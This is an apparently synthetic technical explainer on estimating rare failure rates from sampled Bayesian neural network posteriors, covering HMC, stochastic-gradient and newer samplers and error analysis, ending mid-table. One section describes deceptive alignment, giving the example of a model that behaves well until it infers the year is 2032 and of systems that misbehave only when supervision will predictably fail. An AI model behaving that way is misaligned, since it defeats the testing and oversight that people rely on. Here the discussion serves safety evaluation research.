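# Estimating rare failure rates of neural networks from sampled weight posteriors

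## What a posterior-averaged failure rate measures

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to fit example data and ends with one setting of them. A Bayesian treatment instead produces a probability distribution over all possible settings, called the posterior, which gives more probability to settings that fit the data well and were plausible beforehand. Researchers usually draw networks from the posterior to average the networks' predictions, but they can also average how often the networks fail. This second average is the posterior-averaged failure rate. It is reliable enough when failures are common. When failures are rare, say one input in a million, a few unusual networks can account for nearly all of the average, and a sample of networks may not include any of them.

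### The posterior and the Bayesian model average

The symbol $w$ stands for all of a network's weights. The calculation starts from a prior, $p(w)$, a distribution over weights that the modeller picks before looking at the data. The usual default gives every weight the same bell curve centred on zero. Even with this default, the width of the curve makes some functions more likely than others. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, drew random functions from one-input networks with 1,000 hidden units, and got wigglier ones when he raised the standard deviation of the input weights from 1 to 5.

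The data enter through the likelihood, $p(\text{data} \mid w)$, which is the probability of the observed outputs according to the network with weights $w$. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood to give the posterior:

$$p(w \mid \text{data}) = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\text{data})}$$

The denominator is a single number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, and nobody can compute it for a large network. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, call this the key challenge. But the denominator cancels in the ratio of the posterior at two settings, and these ratios are enough for sampling.

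To predict the output $y$ for a new input $x$, a Bayesian does not look for the best $w$. The prediction is an average over all of them, each weighted by its posterior probability. This is the Bayesian model average, which Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, write as

$$p(y \mid x, \text{data}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \text{data})\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

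where $w_1, \dots, w_S$ are networks drawn from the posterior. There is a safety argument for averaging. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers two explanations that fit the observations equally well, only one of which predicts that some action will cause harm. Picking one of them amounts to a coin toss between alarm and false comfort, whereas the average keeps the possible harm in the estimate at half weight.

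Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the standard way to draw weights from the posterior. In its simplest form, the algorithm starts from some setting of the weights and repeatedly proposes a small change, which it accepts or rejects by a rule that depends only on the ratio of the posterior densities after and before the change. The rule guarantees that in the long run the chain spends time in each region of weight space in proportion to the region's posterior probability, so after an initial stretch the visited settings can stand in for draws from the posterior. A finite run may not match these proportions, because neighbouring states of the chain resemble each other and the chain may never have reached some regions.

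### Per-network failure rate, failing share, averaged failure rate

Here, a failure is a yes-or-no property of a network's output, such as a classifier reading a stop sign as a speed limit or an assistant recommending a lethal dose. Let $F(w,x)$ equal 1 if the network with weights $w$ fails on input $x$, and 0 if it does not. Failures that don't look like yes-or-no properties can sometimes be put in this form. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) does this for "the model writes buggy code" by giving the output to a second model with a fixed question about bugs and checking whether the answer ends in yes. If the network picks its outputs partly at random, as chatbots usually do, the random bits can count as part of the input, a convention mentioned in *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025).

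A failure rate also needs a distribution over inputs, $D$, which somebody has to state. With $D$ fixed, there are two natural ways to average $F$. Averaging over inputs gives the per-network failure rate, and averaging over the posterior gives the failing share, the posterior probability that a drawn network fails on one particular input:

$$r(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[F(w,x)] \qquad\qquad q(x) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid \text{data})}\,[F(w,x)]$$

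The averaged failure rate $R$ is the mean of $r(w)$ over the posterior. It is also the mean of $q(x)$ over inputs, because

$$R = \mathbb{E}_w\,[r(w)] = \mathbb{E}_w\, \mathbb{E}_x\,[F(w,x)] = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_w\,[F(w,x)] = \mathbb{E}_x\,[q(x)]$$

Failures can be recorded in a table with a row for each network, a column for each input, and a 1 in each cell where the network fails on the input and a 0 elsewhere. Then $r(w)$ is the mean of a row, with columns weighted by $D$, and $q(x)$ is the mean of a column, with rows weighted by posterior probability. The mean of the whole table, $R$, is the same whether one averages $r(w)$ over the rows or $q(x)$ over the columns. This assumes that the input does not depend on which network was drawn. An attacker who studies one network and tailors inputs to it breaks this assumption. Each row then has its own distribution over columns, and $R$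 is no longer the mean of $q(x)$ under any single $D$.

Software engineers have long used the same table, with programs in place of networks. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a model due to Eckhardt and Lee, in which a program is drawn at random from all those that a development process might have produced. A score of 1 marks a failure, and $\theta(x)$, which is the same quantity as $q(x)$, is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on the demand $x$. Eckhardt and Lee recognized that $\theta(x)$ varies between demands because some are harder to process correctly. The same holds for a posterior over networks. An $R$ of one in 10,000 could mean that all the networks fail on the same few inputs, or that each network fails on different inputs.

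For a network whose output is a fixed function of its input, $q(x)$ is the Bayesian model average applied to the event "failure". $R$ is the expected failure rate of a single network drawn from the posterior and used alone. It can differ from the failure rate of a system that pools many networks and acts on the pooled answer. For example, if $q(x)$ is 1% on every input for a yes-or-no classifier, $R$ is 1%, but a majority vote over the whole posterior never fails.

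### When one network in a hundred is bad

Suppose that 99% of the posterior consists of networks that fail once in a million inputs, and the remaining 1% of networks that fail once in a hundred. A split like this could arise if the bad networks fail on inputs unlike anything in the training data, because then the likelihood gives no reason to prefer the good ones. The averaged failure rate is

$$R = 0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times 10^{-2} \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-4}$$

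or about 1 in 10,000. The bad networks supply 99% of that figure. The median network fails once in a million inputs, so it is about 100 times safer than $R$ would suggest, and in fact no network in this posterior has a failure rate anywhere near $R$.

So $R$ is a poor estimate of the failure rate of one fixed network. Once a developer has deployed a network with weights $w$, its failure rate is $r(w)$, which here is either $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-2}$. $R$ is the probability that a network drawn at random from the posterior fails on one input drawn from $D$. Over many inputs, the chance of any failure also depends on whether the same network handles them all. If a single drawn network handles 10,000 inputs, a good one has about a 1% chance of failing at least once and a bad one is almost certain to, so the overall chance of any failure is about 2%. If a new network were drawn for every input, that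 chance would be about 64%. The expected number of failures is roughly one in both cases, but with a single network, nearly all of the expected failures come from the 1% of draws that pick a bad network, which fails about 100 times on average.

People also confuse $R$ with the posterior probability that $r(w)$ exceeds some limit. A regulator might want the probability that a network fails on more than 1 in 1,000 inputs. In the example that probability is 1%, and it would still be 1% if the bad networks failed on every input, although $R$ would be 100 times larger. The table compares the example with two other posteriors that have practically the same $R$.

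| Posterior | $R$ | Median $r(w)$ | Probability that $r(w)$ exceeds 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every network fails on 1 input in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| 99% fail once in a million inputs, 1% once in a hundred | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1% |
| 1 network in 10,000 always fails, the others never do | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0.01% |

$R$ does bound the exceedance probability from above. By Markov's inequality, the posterior probability that $r(w) \geq t$ is at most $R/t$. For $t = 0.01$, the bound for the 99%/1% posterior is 1.01%, very close to the true 1%, but in the other two rows of the table it is far above the true value.

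If the limit is zero, the question is whether a network ever fails. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) studies this version. It defines probabilistic safety as the posterior probability that a drawn network gives a safe output on every point of a stated set of inputs $T$. This definition involves no distribution over inputs, so a network with one unsafe point in $T$ counts the same as a network with a million. The paper computes certified lower bounds on this probability for an approximate posterior, in a few minutes even for networks with millions of weights. If all the inputs in $D$ come from $T$, then $R$ is at most one minus the probabilistic safety, so a lower bound on safety gives an upper bound on $R$. Every network in the 99%/1% posterior fails on some input, so the probabilistic safety over the full range of inputs is zero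 and the bound on $R$ is not useful.

### Why measure failures this rare

An ordinary test runs the network on sampled inputs and counts failures. If the true failure rate is one in a million, a test of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of recording no failures. The same network would fail about ten times over ten million queries in deployment. Wu and Hilton note that when the failure probability is well below $1/n$, the failure count from $n$ samples is almost always zero, so it can't be used to distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. Their experiments cover probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, as do those in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026). Parulekar and Liu add that language models now run at a scale where a low-probability event can eventually become a certainty.

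Rare failures matter partly because networks are used so many times, but Hilton thinks the main reason is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in testing and the inputs in service. A failure rate depends on both the network and the input distribution $D$. If the inputs that trigger a failure make up a millionth of $D$ and become a thousand times more common, the failure rate rises to one in a thousand. If an attacker finds one of these inputs and sends nothing else, the rate rises to 1. Hilton's example is a model that infers the current date from its input, behaves as intended until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. A tester could try to trigger the failure with fake newspapers from 2032, but an intelligent system might well detect the inconsistencies.

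That example is a case of deceptive alignment, in which a system with harmful aims behaves well for as long as it suspects a test. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* builds its argument around such cases. It describes an engineering assistant $M$ and a detector $C$ that flags any suggestion that would cause large-scale harm. The quantity to estimate is the probability that $C$ flags $M(x)$ when $x$ is drawn from a stated distribution. Even billions of samples might contain no such $x$. But a deceptive system would presumably sometimes misjudge its situation and act harmfully during a test. This would give it a higher failure probability than a benign system, even if both probabilities are far too small for a red team (people who search deliberately for bad inputs) to find an example. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research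 agenda, lists low-probability estimation as an open problem for a similar reason. A system that means to subvert supervision may misbehave only on the rare occasions when supervision will predictably fail, and benchmarks with small samples miss those occasions.

Someone in Hilton's audience asked why a probability under an ordinary distribution should reveal anything about a hostile one. Hilton replied that the tester doesn't have to guess the exact triggering input, only a distribution broad enough to include some, though he more or less conceded that this was a partial answer. For example, testers can randomise the president's name and other details that might reveal that a newspaper is fake, and hope that the model treats some combination as real. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that if a deceptive system can recognise a particular input as a good opportunity, and the testers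 can neither anticipate nor construct that input, no estimate over their distribution will include it. A small failure rate is therefore evidence about the stated $D$, and about other distributions only to the extent that $D$ covers them.

### Rare inputs and rare networks

Both the Alignment Research Center and UK AISI pose the problem for one model with known weights $w$, so the target is $r(w)$ and only the input varies. UK AISI's agenda has a separate entry on Bayesian methods, but it concerns an AI that would track its uncertainty over statements in natural language, not a posterior over a network's weights. Estimators for a fixed network can search for rare inputs or avoid that search, but they don't need to account for uncertainty about the weights.

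A warning in the Alignment Research Center's essay applies to estimates of $R$. Even if we could calculate the probability of catastrophe for a random neural network, treating a trained network as a random one would produce a terrible estimate. A posterior is a much better reference class than networks with random weights because it takes the training data into account. But it still replaces the network at hand with a population, and dangerous networks may be rare in that population.

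In the 99%/1% posterior, a few hundred test inputs would expose nearly any bad network, since each fails on one input in a hundred. The difficulty is drawing a bad network at all. Fifty independent draws include none with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%, and the estimate of $R$ is then about one in a million, 100 times too low. Testing each of those fifty networks on a billion inputs would not correct this, though it would measure each one's failure rate to within about 3%. With probability of about 31%, the sample contains exactly one bad network, and the estimate is roughly 1 in 5,000, twice the true value. No sample of fifty can give an estimate close to $R$, because the share of bad networks in the sample is either zero or at least 2%, while their share of the posterior is 1%.

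Testing an extra input takes one run of the network, but sampling an extra network can take far more computation. Izmailov and colleagues, who used an accurate but slow form of MCMC, report that a single draw can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

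## Drawing weight samples from the posterior

A Markov chain that proposes small random changes is far too slow for a modern network. When a network has hundreds of thousands of weights, almost any random change big enough to alter its behaviour also makes it fit the data much worse. The chain rejects such changes, and the ones it accepts barely change the weights. Practical samplers instead use the gradient of the log posterior density, which is the list of its slopes with respect to each weight. Ordinary training follows the same gradient towards a maximum of the density, but a sampler must not stop there.

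The samplers below trade accuracy for speed in different ways. Even if a sampler approximates the bulk of the posterior well, its estimate of the share of unusual networks may still be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) borrows an idea from mechanics. Imagine the weights as the position of a particle that slides without friction over a landscape of height $-f(w)$, where

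$$f(w) = \log p(\text{data} \mid w) + \log p(w)$$

is the log posterior density up to an unknown constant. Networks with high posterior density lie in the valleys. Each iteration gives the particle a random push, lets it slide for a set time $\tau$, and proposes the place where it ends up as the next network:

1. Draw a momentum $m$, with one entry per weight, from a standard normal distribution.
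2. Simulate the slide in $\tau/\Delta$ short steps of size $\Delta$. Each one is a leapfrog step, which updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step, and the momentum by another half:
$$m \leftarrow m + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \Delta\, m, \qquad m \leftarrow m + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w)$$
3. Call the end point $(w', m')$. Move to $w'$ with probability
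$$\min\{1,\; \exp\left(H(w,m) - H(w',m')\right)\}, \qquad H(w,m) = -f(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2$$
and otherwise stay at $w$.
4. Record the current weights as a sample and start again with a fresh momentum.

$H$ is the particle's total energy, the sum of its height and its energy of motion. $H$ stays constant for a real frictionless particle, so a perfect simulation would pass the test in step 3 every time. The leapfrog steps replace a smooth path with short straight pieces, so $H$ drifts a little. The accept-or-reject test, called the Metropolis-Hastings correction, compensates for this drift exactly, so the chain's long-run distribution is the true posterior even if the steps are fairly coarse.

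The user has to choose $\tau$ and $\Delta$. A longer slide takes the particle further from where it began, so that successive samples resemble each other less. The case of a single weight whose posterior is a bell curve with standard deviation $\alpha$ shows how long is long enough. The particle then swings like a mass on a spring, and from position $w_0$ and momentum $m_0$ it follows

$$w(t) = w_0 \cos(t/\alpha) + \alpha\, m_0 \sin(t/\alpha)$$

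At $t = \pi\alpha/2$, a quarter of a full swing, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1. The new position is $\alpha m_0$, which depends only on the fresh random momentum and not on $w_0$, so one iteration produces an independent draw. Izmailov and colleagues recommend $\tau = \pi\alpha/2$ for whole networks, with $\alpha$ set to the prior's standard deviation. They argue that in a large network the prior mostly sets the scale of the posterior, and in their samples most weights did vary about as much as the prior allows. A network's posterior is not a simple bell curve, though, so one slide of this length doesn't guarantee an independent network.

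The step size $\Delta$ determines how many gradients each slide needs and how often the test accepts the result. Izmailov and colleagues ran short trial chains with the test switched off and recorded the average probability that it would have accepted. This was 72% at a step size of $10^{-5}$, 46% at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 22% at $10^{-4}$ and 12.5% at $5 \times 10^{-4}$. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) explain in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* that the squared energy error grows in proportion to the number of weights, and that the acceptance rate depends exponentially on this squared error. A larger network therefore needs a smaller step to keep the same acceptance rate, which slows the chain down.

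### The full-batch reference run

Izmailov and colleagues wanted to approximate the posterior as accurately as they could, regardless of how much compute it took, so they ran HMC and computed every gradient on the full training set. They trained a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images so that the data would divide evenly over 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning.

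They also adapted the network to the method. They replaced batch normalization, which makes the output for one training image depend on the other images processed with it, with a component that treats each image separately. Swapping the usual activation function for a smooth one raised the acceptance rate. They trained on the original images only, without the usual random crops and flips, because random changes to the data would make the posterior density itself random.

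With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, the quarter-swing rule gives 70,248 leapfrog steps per sample, each of which requires a pass through all the training images. One sample took about an hour. The team ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each, and kept the next 240, for a total of 720. Including the discarded samples, the HMC run produced 870 samples and required about 61 million passes through the data. This is consistent with the team's statement that the run used as much computation as over 60 million epochs of ordinary training (an epoch is one pass). They trained their ordinary networks for 500 epochs each, so the same computation could have trained more than 120,000 of them.

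Even this run yields few networks for estimating $R$. When the test rejects a proposal, HMC records the old weights again, so if the 72% acceptance rate from the trial run held throughout, the 720 samples contain only about 520 distinct networks. If all 720 were independent draws, a kind of network that makes up 1% of the posterior would appear about seven times, but one that makes up 1 in 10,000 would have a 93% chance of not appearing.

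A second run, on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, produced 1,200 samples, each of which took 24,836 leapfrog steps and 105 seconds. Izmailov and colleagues wanted a reference for judging methods that need less compute, and they say they don't propose HMC as a practical method.

### Stochastic-gradient samplers

Most of the cost comes from computing each gradient on the whole training set. Ordinary training avoids this by estimating the gradient from a small random batch. Stochastic-gradient MCMC does the same. Its basic form is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. The update is

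$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\hat g(w_t) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\xi_t, \qquad \hat g(w) = \nabla \log p(w) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size, $\xi_t$ is fresh standard normal noise, $N$ is the size of the training set and $n$ the size of the batch. The factor $N/n$ scales the batch up so that $\hat g$ equals the full gradient on average. Without the noise term, the update would be ordinary training and would settle near a peak of the posterior. The noise keeps knocking the weights away from the peak, and its size is such that, for very small steps, the two effects balance and the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

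SGLD needs far less computation per sample than HMC. Izmailov and colleagues used batches of 80 images, so SGLD made 512 updates with the computation HMC needs for one leapfrog step. After a warm-up of 1,000 epochs, each of their SGLD chains ran for 9,000 epochs and yielded 900 samples, or one per ten epochs, compared with one per 70,248 for HMC. SGLD samples taken that close together are likely to be more alike than HMC samples, so the saving per independent network is smaller.

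SGLD moves in a random walk, since each update forgets the direction of the last. Adding momentum gives stochastic-gradient HMC. The chain keeps a velocity $v$ and updates

$$v \leftarrow (1 - \gamma h)\, v + h\, \hat g(w) + \sqrt{2\gamma h}\;\xi, \qquad w \leftarrow w + h\, v$$

where $h$ is the step size and $\gamma$ a friction coefficient. The velocity accumulates any slope that persists from batch to batch, while the random differences between batches partly cancel, so the chain travels further in a consistent direction. Friction drains the energy that the noise keeps adding.

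A small step size is accurate but tends to leave the chain near its starting point. A cyclical schedule addresses this by starting with a large step size, shrinking it over many updates, and then abruptly raising it again. The large steps carry the chain to a new region, and the user collects samples only towards the end of each cycle, when the steps are small. However, the schedule does not ensure that the fraction of cycles ending in a region matches that region's posterior probability.

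All these methods have two biases that running the chain for longer does not remove. The batch gradient contains random error, which acts as extra noise on top of the noise that the algorithm adds deliberately. And there is no accept-or-reject test to correct the errors of a finite step size, because the test would need the posterior density on the full data. A single weight with a bell-shaped posterior of variance $\sigma^2$ shows both biases. If the batch gradient has error variance $V$, the long-run variance of an SGLD chain works out as

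$$\sigma^2_{\text{chain}} = \sigma^2 \cdot \frac{1 + \epsilon V/4}{1 - \epsilon/(4\sigma^2)}$$

Batch noise raises the numerator and the missing test lowers the denominator. Both errors vanish as $\epsilon$ shrinks, but the number of updates the chain needs to cross the posterior grows as $1/\epsilon$.

A modest error in width has little effect on an average prediction but a large effect on tail probabilities. Suppose a network becomes dangerous when this weight is more than five standard deviations above its mean. Under the true posterior, the probability is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the chain's standard deviation is 10% too large, the threshold is only about 4.5 of the chain's standard deviations above the mean, and the chain overestimates the probability by a factor of nearly ten. The same error reduces the share of draws within one true standard deviation of the mean only from 68% to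 64%.

In this example the bias makes the estimated danger too high, but in a real network it could make it too high or too low. Izmailov and colleagues found that SGLD was slightly less confident than HMC on CIFAR-10. A variant of SGLD with momentum, cyclical step sizes and a preconditioner (a separate scaling for each weight) was slightly more confident than HMC.

### How close cheaper methods come to HMC

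Izmailov and colleagues also used their HMC samples to assess other approximations. One was a deep ensemble of 50 networks, each trained in the ordinary way from a different random start. Another was mean-field variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a separate bell curve for each weight and adjusts the centres and widths to match the posterior as well as possible.

For each method, they compared the averaged predictions with HMC's on the CIFAR-10 test images. Agreement is the share of images on which both methods give the highest probability to the same label. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over images. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if the two methods never give probability to the same class for any image. The HMC row below compares one chain with the other two combined, which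 indicates how much HMC runs differ from each other.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against two others | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical steps and preconditioner | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 |
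| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

Momentum and cyclical steps each brought the predictions a little closer to HMC's. The deep ensemble, which is not designed to sample the posterior, came about as close as SGLD and clearly closer than variational inference. Accuracy is a poor guide to how close a method's predictions are to HMC's, since cyclical stochastic-gradient HMC had almost exactly the same accuracy as HMC but disagreed with it on about 7% of the images.

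These distances are too large to be reassuring about rare failures. Suppose a system samples its label from the averaged probabilities, and a failure is a particular kind of wrong label. If the total variation between two methods is 0.1, their failure rates on the test images can differ by as much as 0.1, which is a thousand times larger than an $R$ of 1 in 10,000. Even with the 0.074 between HMC chains, one chain could have a failure rate of zero and the others a rate of several per cent. The true differences may be much smaller, but comparing averaged predictions over a whole test set can't establish that.

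This comparison did not include the Laplace approximation, which fits a single Gaussian around a trained network and sets its widths from the curvature of the log posterior there. Izmailov and colleagues expect such single-peaked approximations to miss many good solutions. When they plotted the posterior density on a plane through three samples from one HMC chain, the samples appeared to lie in three separate peaks. Sommer and Rügamer compared Laplace with sampling on a small airfoil regression task. Sampling gave the test data a higher average likelihood, which is evidence that it predicts better, but not necessarily that it is closer to the posterior.

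### Newer samplers

Several recent methods try to get closer to HMC's quality at something like the cost of ordinary training. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues call theirs microcanonical Langevin ensembles, or MILE. They train several networks separately, as for a deep ensemble, and start one chain from each. The chain follows

$$dw = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^\top)\left(\frac{\nabla f(w)}{d-1}\,dt + \eta\,dW\right)$$

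where $u$ is a direction of unit length, $d$ is the number of weights, $dW$ is random noise and $\eta$ sets its strength. The factor $I - uu^\top$ removes any push along the current direction, so the gradient and the noise can turn the particle but never speed it up or slow it down.

MILE has no accept-or-reject test. Sommer and colleagues divide the total error into three parts, which come from starting in the wrong place, using a finite step size, and having finitely many samples. They argue that slightly reducing the step size makes the step-size error negligible compared with the other two, whereas the test would require much smaller steps. So they start the chains from trained networks to reduce the starting error, and during warm-up they tune the step size based on how much the energy fluctuates.

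MILE runs each chain for 60,000 steps, with two gradient evaluations per step. The first 50,000 steps are warm-up, and MILE keeps either 1,000 or 100 networks from the remaining 10,000. The main competitor, an ensemble of chains that use the No-U-Turn Sampler, needed about nine times as many gradients. This sampler is a form of HMC that sets its trajectory length automatically. On a data set of protein measurements, training the networks took 12 minutes. Sampling then took another 20 minutes with MILE and 153 with the No-U-Turn Sampler. These networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 16 units, and the largest network in the paper has about 106,000 weights.

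MILE computes its gradients on the full training set, which limits how much data it can handle. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) develops versions that use small batches, but this brings back the batch noise that MILE avoids.

Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, present a sampler designed to reduce the error from batch noise. It divides the training data at random into batches, takes one step with each batch in turn, and then goes through the same batches in reverse order. Each step is also symmetric, with a push from the gradient between two half steps of motion with friction and noise. The leading errors cancel over a forward and backward sweep. The remaining bias shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving the step cuts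 the bias to a quarter, compared with a half for standard stochastic-gradient methods. The proof assumes a posterior with a single, well-behaved peak.

In a one-dimensional test, Paulin and colleagues got about equally good results without the reverse sweep, by shuffling the data and going through all the batches. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using every batch equally often.

A neural network's posterior does not have a single peak, so Paulin and colleagues change the target. They train a network for 20 epochs, the last five of which they spend averaging the weights along the way, and call the result $w^*$. They then sample from

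$$p^*(w) \propto p(w \mid \text{data})\, \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert w - w^* \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

with $\rho \approx 0.14$. The extra factor pulls the chain back towards $w^*$, and hard walls keep every weight within $6\rho$ of its trained value. Sampling takes 40 epochs, twice as long as the training. To cover more ground they repeat the whole procedure from several trained networks. On clothing images, hair colour and chest X-rays, the resulting ensembles were slightly more accurate than equally large ensembles of trained networks, and their probabilities matched the observed frequencies considerably better. But Paulin and colleagues acknowledge that the local distribution can be far from the full posterior. An average failure rate computed from it describes networks in the neighbourhood of trained ones. If the dangerous networks lie elsewhere, it leaves them out however long the chains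 run.

Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, keep the full posterior as an option and try to save time by running many samplers in parallel. Their method is sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of $N$ networks from the prior to the posterior in stages. At stage $j$ the target is

$$p_j(w) \propto p(\text{data} \mid w)^{\lambda_j}\, p(w)$$

and $\lambda_j$ rises from 0, where the data have no influence, to 1, where the target is the posterior. At each stage the algorithm weights every network by how much better it fits the new target than the old one, resamples the population according to these weights, and then moves each network with some steps of HMC or another MCMC method. Badly fitting networks die out and well-fitting ones multiply.

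The stages also yield an estimate $Z$ of $p(\text{data})$, the denominator in Bayes' rule. Liang and colleagues run $P$ populations independently and weight each one's average by its $Z$. Under standard assumptions about the likelihood and the moves, they prove that the expected squared error is at most $C/(NP)$ for some constant $C$. An unweighted average has no such guarantee. In practice, though, if one population's $Z$ is thousands of times larger than the others', the final estimate depends almost entirely on that population.

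Parallel computers cannot shorten the individual moves. Liang and colleagues find that sampling the true posterior takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, however many processors are available, and that with less time the constant $C$ becomes prohibitively large. They trained on 1,200 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 7 and gave each method about as much time as one ordinary training run. Sequential Monte Carlo on the true posterior classified 79.7% of test images correctly and parallel HMC 78.4%, compared with 92.3% for the single trained network. A much longer HMC run reached 93.6%, so the short runs, rather than the posterior, caused the low accuracy.

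Like Paulin and colleagues, they fix this by staying near a trained network. They replace the prior with a bell curve centred on the trained weights, with a tenth of the original variance. Accuracy recovers to 92.2% with one population of ten networks and 93.3% with eight populations. However, the new prior makes networks far from the trained one less probable than the original prior and data imply, so the failure rate $R$ then refers to a different posterior.

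### Scale and cost in 2026

Sommer and Rügamer argue in their 2026 position paper that sampling is ready for wider use. They collect recent results in which it matched or beat conventional training on networks much larger than those in most earlier work. The smallest are a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights and a vision transformer (an image classifier built like a language model) with 22 million, both from the work on small-batch versions of MILE. The largest network they report as sampled in full is a convolutional network with 73 million weights, which was sampled by symmetric minibatch splitting. For Meta's language model Llama 3, researchers sampled 218 million of its 8 billion weights and left the rest fixed.

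They also claim that, once each chain has a good starting point, sampling takes roughly as long as the training that produced it. The timings above broadly support this. On the protein data, MILE took 12 minutes to train and 20 to sample, and Paulin and colleagues used 20 epochs for training and 40 for sampling. Liang and colleagues' figure of more than ten times doesn't contradict the claim, because they measured the time to reach the true posterior from the prior. The faster methods start from networks that already fit the data and mostly sample weights near them.

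Sommer and Rügamer largely accept this limitation. They concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network on a realistic budget, and they regard sampling only as a better approximation than the alternatives. They also defend omitting the accept-or-reject test, arguing that in a large network it rejects so many proposals that the lack of distinct samples does more harm than the bias the test removes. This is plausible for average predictions, where the bias is small compared with other errors, but less obviously true for the share of networks far out in a tail, where a 10% error in the distribution's width can mean a tenfold error in probability.

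Their evidence does not settle the matter, because none of the scores they collect measures tails. The scores are average likelihood on test data, accuracy, calibration (how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies) and, for Llama 3, the ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example, 1% of the networks in the posterior fail on one input in a hundred and the others almost never fail. A sampler that missed the bad networks entirely would give an estimate of $R$ that is 100 times too low. If a failure means giving the correct label a probability near zero, including the bad networks would lower the average probability of the correct label by about 1% on 1% of the inputs, or by 0.01% on every input when each network fails on different ones. In both cases the average log-likelihood would change by about 0.0001. Sommer and Rügamer report it to two decimal places, with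 −0.26 for sampling and −0.30 for a deep ensemble on the ResNet-18. Accuracy would not change, because 1% of the networks cannot outvote the rest.

Many users keep only every tenth or hundredth network from a chain to save disk space. Sommer and Rügamer advise keeping nearly all of them, partly because an accurate tail probability needs more samples than an average prediction does, and possibly different ones. Testing the networks is a bigger obstacle than storing them. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predicting with recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even when ten processor cores share the work. Testing 1,000 stored networks on a million inputs each takes a billion runs, and if the networks come from one short chain, many of those runs repeat nearly the same test.

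## Computing the estimate and its error

Once a sampler has produced its networks, the estimate is a plain average. Call the drawn networks $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and test each one on $m$ inputs from $D$. The estimate of the averaged failure rate is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \hat r_s, \qquad \hat r_s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} F(w_s, x_{sj})$$

where $\hat r_s$ is the measured failure rate of network $s$. Assume for now that the draws are independent and come from the right posterior. Then $\hat R$ equals $R$ on average, and what remains is to work out how far a single estimate is likely to be from $R$.

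### Error from weights and error from inputs

A measured rate $\hat r_s$ differs from $R$ for two reasons. Network $s$ may be better or worse than the average network, and its $m$ test inputs may happen to include more or fewer failures than its true rate implies. The two variances add up, and averaging over $n$ independent networks divides both by $n$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_w[r(w)]}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}_w[r(w)(1-r(w))]}{nm}$$

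Only the second term contains $m$. Testing more inputs shrinks it towards zero, but the first term stays where it is.

For the earlier 99%/1% posterior, testing 50 networks on 1,000 inputs each gives $\hat R$ a standard error of about $1.48 \times 10^{-4}$. Testing each on a billion inputs reduces it to $1.41 \times 10^{-4}$, which is still larger than $R$. The table gives the number of networks needed for a standard error of 10% of $R$, for this posterior and two others with nearly the same $R$.

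| Posterior | Networks needed, one input each | Networks needed, unlimited inputs each |
|---|---|---|
| Every network fails on 1 input in 10,000 | 1 million | 1 |
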